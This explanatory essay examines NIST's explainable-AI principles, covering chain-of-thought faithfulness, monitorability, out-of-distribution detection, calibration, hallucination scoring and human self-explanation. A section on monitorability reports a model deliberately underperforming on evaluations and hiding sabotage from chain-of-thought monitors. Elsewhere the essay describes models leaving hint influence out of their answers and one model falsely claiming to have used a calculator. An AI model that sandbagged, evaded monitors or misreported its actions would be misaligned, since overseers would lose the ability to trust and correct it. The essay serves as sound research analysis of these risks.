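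### Testing chains of thought

Researchers can adapt the deletion test to a chain of thought. Tamera Lanham and co-workers cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it wrote. Lanham's team found that how much the answer depended on the chain varied a great deal from task to task.

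Another test plants a reason that the tester knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Their developers had released the parameters of all 12, and the models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The test, whose design comes from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
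2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as the user's own suggestion or an answer in the question's metadata.
3. If the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges its influence.

Of the 498 questions, 300 came from a general test of academic knowledge and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint.

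Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or came from the user's suggestion (53.9%). The low rate for user suggestions matters because users often suggest answers to chatbots. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in metadata and hints about how a grader would mark the answer.

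A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These rates are less exact than they look because they depend on a judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the cases with a text search followed by a panel of three language models, and used another language model to check the results. In a related analysis of the same 10,276 cases, three classification methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The large differences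 between models probably don't depend on the classification method, but differences of a few points might.

How often a model acknowledges using a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single score for how truthfully a model reports its reasons would hide this difference.

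Part of a chain of thought can be guaranteed to show how a system computed its answer. Lyu and co-workers had a language model translate a question into a short computer program, which an ordinary computer then ran to get the answer. But the program doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did, and the method doesn't work for questions that a program can't express.

### When a chain of thought becomes harder to monitor

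Developers also read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch a system doing something it should not. For this purpose, a chain only has to contain enough to reveal bad behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. It need not be a complete account of the model's reasoning. Young cites Baker and co-workers, who argue that a chain can be useful for monitoring even when it is not fully faithful.

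Recent evidence suggests this property can get worse as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes hide certain acts of sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it for most lengths of output.

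OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems plausible, since a model that must write down its steps to solve a hard problem has fewer ways to hide them.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors that raise such flags rely on the chain of thought, a model could receive fewer flags either by behaving better or by writing less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

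Changes in design could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until models did most of their reasoning in numbers nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

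### The conflict with Meaningful

Even if we had a perfect test of accuracy, people might not be able to follow an accurate explanation. A pruned attribution graph is still far too long for a loan applicant, and any explanation short enough for her has to leave out most of the process.

Phillips and colleagues recognise this conflict and find that other writers disagree about which side matters more. They quote Adrian Weller, who compares a faithful explanation to a witness's oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Leilani Gilpin and co-workers say that the trade-off between completeness and readability must not hide important limitations of the system.

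NIST responds by being flexible about how to measure accuracy. Phillips and colleagues also suggest that a system is more explainable if it can produce more than one type of explanation. The bank could send the applicant a short letter and give its regulator the scores, the code and the test results. This eases the conflict because one document doesn't have to serve both purposes, but the letter still needs its own standard for accuracy.

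The weakness of this approach is that it has no pass mark. Suppose an applicant's estimated risk is 0.50 above the average, and the three factors in her letter account for 0.30, or 60%, of that difference. One bank could call the letter accurate because that is more than half, while another might insist on 90%. NIST's principle gives a regulator no reason to prefer either standard. A bank could also choose whichever test made its explanations look best. For example, it could report that its stand-in agrees with its model 95% of the time but leave out that the two use different facts. This supports ITI's view that nobody should use the principles to certify products yet.

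A single pass mark for every system would also be a mistake, because a tornado warning can't be as complete as an engineer's log. But a regulator could let explanations be as short as their readers need and still require them to give only reasons the model used. The bank would then have to drop any letter that gave income as the reason for a decision based on postcode, and it could state in the others how much of the decision the listed reasons account for.

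## Can a system recognise when it should not answer?

Phillips and colleagues illustrate the Knowledge Limits principle with a bird classifier. It should decline to name a species when shown an apple, which is outside its domain, or a bird too blurred to identify with confidence. These cases need different checks, because a classifier can name a species for an apple with high confidence.

### Why a classifier can call an apple a robin

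A classifier that knows three species first computes a raw score for each. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the scores are 4 for robin, 1 for wren and 0 for crow, the powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The probabilities are therefore about 94%, 5% and 2%. (They add up to 101% only because of rounding.)

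Softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the species on the list. If an apple's red skin raises the score for robin a few points above the others, the classifier will report a robin with high confidence. The Future of Life Institute raised this problem in its comments on NIST's draft, noting that typical classifiers are built as if their training classes cover everything they could be shown. It argued that a probability alone should not satisfy the principle.

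Softmax also discards information, because its output depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −1, −4 and −5 give the same three probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, even though the low scores might have been a sign that the picture resembled none of the species.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-domain detection, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data. The system rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reviews several such scores and treats the highest softmax probability as a baseline. Other methods use the model's highest raw output, or the "energy", which is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by.

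Here are three invented pictures with their results.

| Picture | Scores for robin, wren and crow | Highest probability | Highest score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear robin | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 4 | 4.07 |
| Apple | −1, −4, −5 | 94% | −1 | −0.93 |
| Small bird that could be a robin or a wren | 3, 3, 0 | 49% | 3 | 3.72 |

A rule that rejected everything below 70% would accept the apple and reject the unclear bird as if it were not a bird. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns of the second mistake, which can affect any familiar input near the boundary between two classes. The highest score and the energy both separate the apple from the birds, but only because this apple has low raw scores. If the apple had scored 4, 1 and 0, none of these numbers would have distinguished it from the robin.

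Other detectors compare the state of a layer inside the network with its typical states for the training classes. They usually do better than detectors that use probabilities, according to the same paper, but they depend on what the network has learned. A network that tells its three species apart by colour and size might represent a small red apple in much the same way as a robin.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that many detectors test whether an input produces an unusual internal state or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from outside the training distribution. The paper argues that such detectors make unavoidable errors, partly because the best way to measure distance depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which developers don't have. Even if developers improve a bird classifier by collecting pictures of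 fruit, they can't cover everything else that isn't a bird.

Small changes in the input may be harder to detect than an unrelated object such as an apple. The Future of Life Institute imagined a classifier trained on cardinals only in low-resolution summer photographs, and on a similar species in sharper winter ones. It might mistake a cardinal in winter for the other species. A detector might find nothing unusual, since the training data included both winter scenes and red birds. A network that reads chest X-rays could fail in the same way at a new hospital with different scanners or sicker patients.

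Testing the network at other hospitals would reveal this problem. NIST weakened the principle on this point when it dropped the word "tested" from Phillips and Przybocki's version, because developers can design a network for every hospital and test it at only one.

### Does the confidence match the results?

For the blurred bird, the system needs a confidence figure that people can rely on. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) with a strict standard that Dawid proposed for weather forecasts in 1982. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A classifier that is 90% confident about each of 200 pictures should get about 180 right, and it is overconfident if it gets only 140 right.

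Developers can often reduce overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by the same number, which they choose using labelled pictures held back from training. Dividing 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the probability of a robin from 94% to about 74%. Robin still comes first, so the classifier's answers don't change.

A calibrated system may be unable to tell which answers to withhold. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. To withhold the right answers, a system needs to be more confident when it is correct than when it is wrong. Good calibration on pictures of birds also doesn't predict how confident the system will be about a picture of an apple.

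### Declining to answer

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 86 right. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, it gets 76 of the other 80 right, or 95%. Declining 20 at random would have left its accuracy at about 86%, so the improvement shows that its confidence helps identify its wrong answers. But users also lose 10 correct answers to avoid 10 wrong ones.

Phillips and Przybocki saw a use for this in voice recognition, where systems already declare a match if a score passes a threshold. They suggested adding a range of scores for which the system makes no decision. The system could then decline to answer when a recording is poor or too short, or when the speaker is yelling, crying or laughing.

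Conformal prediction offers an alternative to declining, which is to give several possible answers. For a bird classifier, it could work as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 99 labelled pictures that it did not see in training.
2. Record the probability it gave to the correct species in each picture.
3. Find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For each new picture, list every species with a probability of at least 15%.

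The clear robin gets a list with one name, and the unclear bird gets "robin or wren", which is more useful than a refusal. If the new pictures come from the same source as the 99, the list will contain the correct species at least 90% of the time. This is because the probability given to a new picture's correct species is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, and the list omits that species only if its probability is among the ten lowest.

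This works even if the classifier isn't calibrated. However, the 90% is an average over all pictures, so the list could miss a rare species much more often than one time in ten. The guarantee also doesn't cover the apple, which would get a list containing only "robin".

### Why language models guess

When language models lack an answer, they often hallucinate, meaning they state a plausible falsehood with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

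"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can learn that a date comes after "her birthday is" without being able to work out which date.

Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge sees an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The result is

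error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own statements pass the judge's cut-off with how often statements in the training data do. It is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is also small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model misjudges 10% of statements, it will therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes, even if its training data contained no errors.

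A related result is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. For example, if a birdwatcher's 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

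These results concern pretrained models, which developers train further before release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an apparently conflicting proof by Xu and co-workers that no language model can agree with the truth on every input. The two claims are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a failure to agree.

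Models also seem to have some of the information they need to abstain. The same paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good outputs.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it will tend to outscore one that always says "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

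Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.)

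The table applies four penalties to the system that got 86 of its 100 answers right.

| Points lost for a mistake | Answers all 100 | Declines 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 76 |
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 44 | 64 |
| 9 | −40 | 40 |

Ordinary scoring favours the system that answers everything over the one that sometimes declines. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the two systems score the same, and a larger penalty favours the system that declines.

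Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer 4,326 factual questions, first in the usual way and then with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The method reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

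The team then stated the scoring rule in each question and repeated the test with the four penalties in the table. Now the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the method, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always answering "I don't know".

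### Newer tests of knowledge limits

Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of little work on systems' knowledge limits, and they did not discuss how to evaluate those limits. The Future of Life Institute had already told NIST that plenty of relevant research existed under other names, such as uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection. The Institute seems to have been right, though many of the tests for language models came later.

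One of these is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and co-workers published in 2025. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), it covers six reasons why a model should not answer a question as posed:

- The question leaves out necessary information.
- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer is a matter of opinion.
- The question has several possible meanings.
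- The answer has changed since the model's training.

The test also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining everything. In the 2026 paper's sample, 3,678 of the 8,220 questions were unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have responded correctly to only about 45% of the questions.

A model can decline to answer without refusing outright, by pointing out that the question rests on a mistake. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and counts such a response as a correct abstention. Markers must also ignore whether the answer is accurate, so a model could pass by declining for a false reason. That would not satisfy NIST, which treats the bird classifier's "no bird found" message as an explanation and therefore requires it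 to be true.

More capable models are not reliably better at abstaining. *EARS* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models often answered questions on AbstentionBench when they should have abstained, and *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and ask for clarification. On such questions, the model matched or beat much larger models without this training. This is good evidence that developers have to train abstention as a separate skill, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives would predict.

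Testing this is difficult because testers rarely know which facts a model has learned. *PhantomBench* avoids the problem by asking about concepts that don't exist, and finds that models treat them much as they treat real but rare ones. *EARS* cautions that artificially altered questions may not resemble real requests.

Another approach is to ask difficult factual questions and count wrong answers separately from refusals. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores each model from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

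Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable also gets about 22% wrong. That is roughly 70% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Carbon's rate is only 11%. By the same arithmetic, Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the rest, so it is much better than Fable at recognising when it should not answer.

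Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But a low rate can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best rate in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### What is a chatbot designed for?

The bird classifier's developers can state its domain as a list of species. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, and people use it to write poems, check contracts and ask about symptoms. If its developers say they designed it for "general assistance", almost no request falls outside its domain, so the first half of the principle rules out very little.

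More specific limits would make the principle useful again. Some concern knowledge, such as events after the model's training, and others concern tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, claimed to have used a calculator when it had none. An organisation that deploys a model can also narrow its domain. A bank might instruct its chatbot to discuss only the bank's own accounts, then test whether it declines a question about chest pain, much as a tester would show the bird classifier an apple.

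Within a broad domain, whether a system should answer depends mostly on the second half of the principle, which concerns confidence. A model might correctly give the capital of Texas but not the birthday of a minor Texan politician, and no list of approved topics could separate the two questions, because both are about Texas.

An AI system that acts on its own has to check its limits before it acts. A chatbot can add a warning to a doubtful answer and leave the decision to the user, but once an agent has sent a payment, it is too late for the user to decide. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to count an AI agent's actions as outputs, and the final report includes actions in its definition of output.

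### Who should judge the limits?

The Center for Data Innovation told NIST that the principle confuses developers, who create a system, with operators, who use it, such as a border agency or a company that screens job applicants. The Center argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use, since harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in healthcare. In its view, only the operator can verify that a system is working under the conditions it was designed for, or decide what level of confidence is enough.

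The pneumonia study supports the Center's point about conditions of use. The training data contained many asthmatic patients, so an out-of-domain detector would have had no basis for rejecting them, and the network's confidence that they were at low risk would have matched the records. The network also could not have determined from a patient's record whether an insurer or a hospital was using it, and only the insurer could safely use those predictions.

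The Center is also right that the required confidence depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a mistake would vary with the application and its users. An answer that is 60% likely to be right may be good enough for a birdwatcher but not for a doctor.

But an operator can't set a sensible threshold unless the system's reported confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and usually only the developer can build and calibrate that measure. A system can also reject an apple without information about who is using it or why. The principle requires a system to operate only within its designed conditions and when sufficiently confident, which is a narrower demand than predicting every harm. NIST's wording puts the whole duty on "a system" and doesn't divide it between developers and operators. The best reading is that developers should build the checks and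 publish the conditions they tested, while operators should choose the threshold and check that their use fits those conditions.

The Future of Life Institute took almost the opposite view from the Center, calling Knowledge Limits "perhaps the most important principle" in the draft and essential for using AI safely. It argued that developers and users who can see a system's limits may catch problems before they cause serious harm. Phillips and colleagues give this some support by citing US Federal Reserve guidance, which lists using a model incorrectly or beyond its limits as one of the two main sources of model risk.

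NIST's case for declining to answer is strongest when someone else can take over. If a network declines to read a blurred X-ray, a radiologist can look at it or order another. If nobody is available, declining may be as harmful as a mistake. A check that usually works can also make people less careful, so they may trust a confident answer in the cases the check misses, such as the cardinal in winter.

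## Do human decision-makers meet the four principles?

When a network gives no reading of an X-ray and a radiologist takes over, she may not be able to explain her decision either. Phillips and colleagues therefore apply their principles to people. They consider only how people explain their own judgments, as doctors, judges and forensic scientists often have to do. They find that people have "only limited ability" to meet the principles, though some of the evidence is stronger than the rest.

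### Putting a judgment into words

People easily meet the Explanation principle, since almost anyone can give some reason for a decision. Phillips and colleagues are more concerned that giving reasons can make the decision worse. Experts seem to do much of their work automatically, which makes it hard to describe, and trying to describe it may interfere with the work. Similarly, people are usually bad at saying whether someone is lying, but they can do better on indirect tests that don't require a verdict.

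In the standard experiment on this interference, published in 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery and asked half of them to describe the robber. Everyone then tried to pick him out from eight photographs, and those who had described him did worse. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. According to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, a meta-analysis and a later large-scale study confirmed it. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found it in both age groups when the culprit was in the line-up.

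The effect doesn't always appear. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a person sometimes helps people recognise them later. *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* suggests that the harm occurs because a description relies on distinctive features, while recognition relies on the face as a whole.

This is good evidence about memory for faces but only indirect evidence about explaining decisions, because the witnesses described what they had seen, not why they chose a photograph, and they did so before choosing. A doctor who explains a diagnosis she has already made can't make it less accurate. But if she knows beforehand that she will have to justify it, she may favour the symptoms that are easiest to name.

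### Jurors and forensic evidence

For the Meaningful principle, Phillips and colleagues ask whether listeners reach the conclusion the speaker intended, and whether they agree on what it is. Their main example is a forensic scientist explaining evidence to a jury. They cite a long study by Jackson and co-workers that found most types of explanation from forensic scientists are misleading or likely to confuse. Attempts to improve these explanations have had inconsistent results.

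A juror can understand a true statement and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose an examiner testifies that only one person in 1,000 has shoes that would leave the print found at a crime scene, and that the defendant is one of them. A juror might conclude that the defendant has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent. But if 100,000 people could have committed the crime, about 100 innocent people would also match. On this evidence alone, the chance that the defendant left the print is only about 1 in 100.

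A bank that explains its model's decisions with probabilities could confuse applicants in the same way. The comparison with juries suggests that replacing the model with a human expert might not solve the problem.

### Reasons for choices people never made

The Explanation Accuracy principle would require people's stated reasons to match the mental processes behind their decisions. Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that people often make up reasons without realising it. For example, people inaccurately report which facial features they use to identify someone, which is a problem for an examiner who has to justify a face match in court.

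*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

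People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Overall, they noticed at most 26% of swaps, including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some people praised a feature that only the swapped face had, so it could not have been their reason for choosing the other face. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Three raters, who didn't know which answers followed a swap, found those answers just as detailed, emotional and certain as the answers about real choices. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, people might usually invent their reasons, even for choices they did make. The ratings don't establish this, because invented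 and true reasons can sound the same.

### Did people really miss the swaps?

Other researchers have replicated the basic result. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer in Singapore and found that participants immediately reported swaps at a similar rate. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad faces.

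However, people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that only about 10% of adolescents reported a swap at once, but more than half did afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with two computer experiments, one with colour photographs and the other with faces. Each person saw eight swaps. At the end, the team revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all of them.

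| Experiment | People | Reported at once | Reported by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 120 | 13% of swaps | At most 26% of swaps |
| Taya and colleagues, faces on a screen | 32 | 17% of swaps | 75% of people reported at least one |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs on a screen | 41 | 56% of swaps | 92% of swaps |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces on a screen | 23 | 60% of swaps | 72% of swaps |

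Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report at the time. Many said they had thought that they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils, which widen in surprise, also widened after swaps they had not reported.

The evidence is much weaker for faces. People later picked out 83% of the unreported swaps of photographs, but only 20 of the 68 unreported swaps of faces (29%). They also wrongly picked about 9% of the face pairs that nobody had swapped, so about six of those 20 could have been lucky guesses. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with real cards, where people might have other reasons for not reporting a swap.

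*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), which Johansson also worked on, made it easy to object by giving 80 people a button marked "I actually prefer the other face". People still accepted the swapped face in 77% of trials, though some of them may have noticed the swap and changed their minds, or not cared.

Reluctance to complain can't explain another result in the study. The computer sometimes pushed the cursor towards the wrong face but then displayed the one the person had wanted. In 59% of these trials, people pressed the button to reject the face they had been trying to choose. It seems that people sometimes work out what they chose from what their hand appeared to do.

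The dispute matters less for Explanation Accuracy than for psychology. In the photograph experiment, ten people never reported a swap at the time, and eight of them later said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. Those explanations were false even though the people knew which picture they had chosen. The remedy would be different, though, because questioning might reveal a person's real reasons, but only if she knows them.

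Phillips and colleagues also cite a finding that signs of a decision can appear in the brain up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of deciding. This timing doesn't show whether the person's explanation of the decision is true. An early signal could reflect a leaning that the person might still overrule, and the report doesn't say how reliably the signals predicted the decision. Even if the decision had already been made, the reason the person gives could still be the real one.

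### Knowing when they might be wrong

Phillips and colleagues review research on Knowledge Limits and find that people, including experts, are generally poor at estimating their overall ability but better at judging whether a particular answer is correct. A student may badly misjudge her class rank, for example, but still know which exam answers she guessed.

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who do badly at a task overrate themselves. Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody had any idea of their rank. If everyone guessed that they were better than 60% of people, someone better than only 10% would be 50 points too high, and someone better than 90% would be 30 points too low. The pattern is therefore good evidence that people judge their rank badly, but it doesn't by itself prove that unskilled people misjudge themselves because they lack skill.

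Phillips and colleagues cite a replication using face perception in which people did not reliably predict their accuracy, but their estimates changed with the difficulty of the task. Other research suggests that people often know when they have made an error, even if nobody tells them.

Eyewitnesses can easily lose this self-knowledge. Across many studies, their confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy. Phillips and colleagues report that confidence does predict accuracy if questioning has not contaminated the witness's memory and little time has passed since the crime. A witness's certainty on the day of a robbery is therefore better evidence than their certainty in court a year later.

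Most of this evidence concerns whether people can sense their limits. The principle also requires a decision-maker to withhold a decision when its confidence is too low, but a doctor who feels unsure may still give a diagnosis because her patient expects one.

### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli and several co-authors argued in 2019 that expecting machines to explain themselves better than people do is a double standard, based partly on an exaggerated idea of how transparent people are. They think a machine's explanation should resemble the reasons people give each other and need not describe the machine's inner workings.

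Søgaard goes further and argues that networks are less opaque than people in practice. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses Eric with it too, and he suspects that his own bushy eyebrows influenced her. A health board could ask Mary, but she may not know whether they did. If a network had made the diagnosis, a computer could print out every calculation it made about Eric. Developers could also record the network's whole training history, while nobody can recover everything that shaped Mary's judgment, including patients she has forgotten.

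A printout too long for anyone to follow wouldn't help Eric much. A better argument for Søgaard's conclusion is that people can run experiments on a network. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph, the board could edit his eyebrows in the photograph and run the network again. The board can't do this with Mary, because she would remember him. Researchers also discovered that Claude had wrongly described how it added two numbers only because they could look inside it. But the board would need access to the network.

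A machine's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. Mary's mistake affects only her own patients, and a second doctor probably wouldn't make it. If 500 hospitals used the same network, they would all make the same mistake, so a second opinion from another of them wouldn't catch it. This is a good reason to examine a network more carefully than any one doctor, especially since one correction could fix the mistake at every hospital.

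People and networks also differ in accountability. Mary can lose her licence, and a board can question her and judge whether her reasons would justify the diagnosis, even if it can't be sure they were her real ones. Responsibility for a network's errors falls on the people who built it or chose to use it, and they need evidence of how it works to find out who was at fault. Søgaard accepts that people may be preferable for reasons other than transparency, including their legal status and the dignity of patients.

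Because people know things that are missing from the data, they can also make safe decisions that they can't fully explain. The doctors who treated the pneumonia patients might have struggled to say how they weighed every symptom, but they knew to send asthmatics to intensive care.

Zerilli and his colleagues are right that human performance matters when an organisation is choosing between a person and a machine. If a hospital rejected a safer, more accurate network because its decisions couldn't be explained, and relied instead on a doctor whose explanations were no more reliable, its patients would be worse off. But their proposal that machines should give human-like reasons is too lenient if those reasons can be false. If a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gave income as the reason in its letter, that would still sound like a good human reason. The bank can test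 its letters by rerunning the model, and it should do so even though nobody could run the same test on a loan officer.

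## Does anyone have to follow the principles?

Nobody has to follow NIST's four principles. NIST writes standards and guidance but doesn't regulate companies, so it wouldn't penalise a lender for ignoring the principles. Laws on credit and personal data may still require the lender to give an applicant reasons for its decision. Parts of the principles also appear in later NIST guidance, which other organisations have adapted and at least one state law mentions by name.

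### What the risk framework kept

Congress told NIST in 2020 to write a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. The guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), recommends that organisations balance seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is that a system should be "explainable and interpretable". The others concern validity, safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness.

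*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework on these characteristics, defines explainability and interpretability separately. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability is the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Broniatowski makes a similar distinction between how an output arose and what it means. For the loan applicant, an explanation might describe how the model combined her income with her missed payments, while an interpretation might be that the bank thinks she is too likely to default.

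The chapter refers readers to the four principles without listing them, but it includes some of their content. It suggests communicating why a system made a particular prediction, as the Explanation principle does, and tailoring descriptions to a person's role, knowledge and skill, which is roughly what the Meaningful principle requires. Its passage on explainability doesn't say that a description has to be true, so it wouldn't rule out a letter that gave income as the reason for a decision based on postcode.

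The framework includes a weaker version of Knowledge Limits, which originally required a system to stay within its limits. The second half of the framework lists outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation should document its system's knowledge limits, and under "measure", it should show that the system can fail safely if used beyond them.

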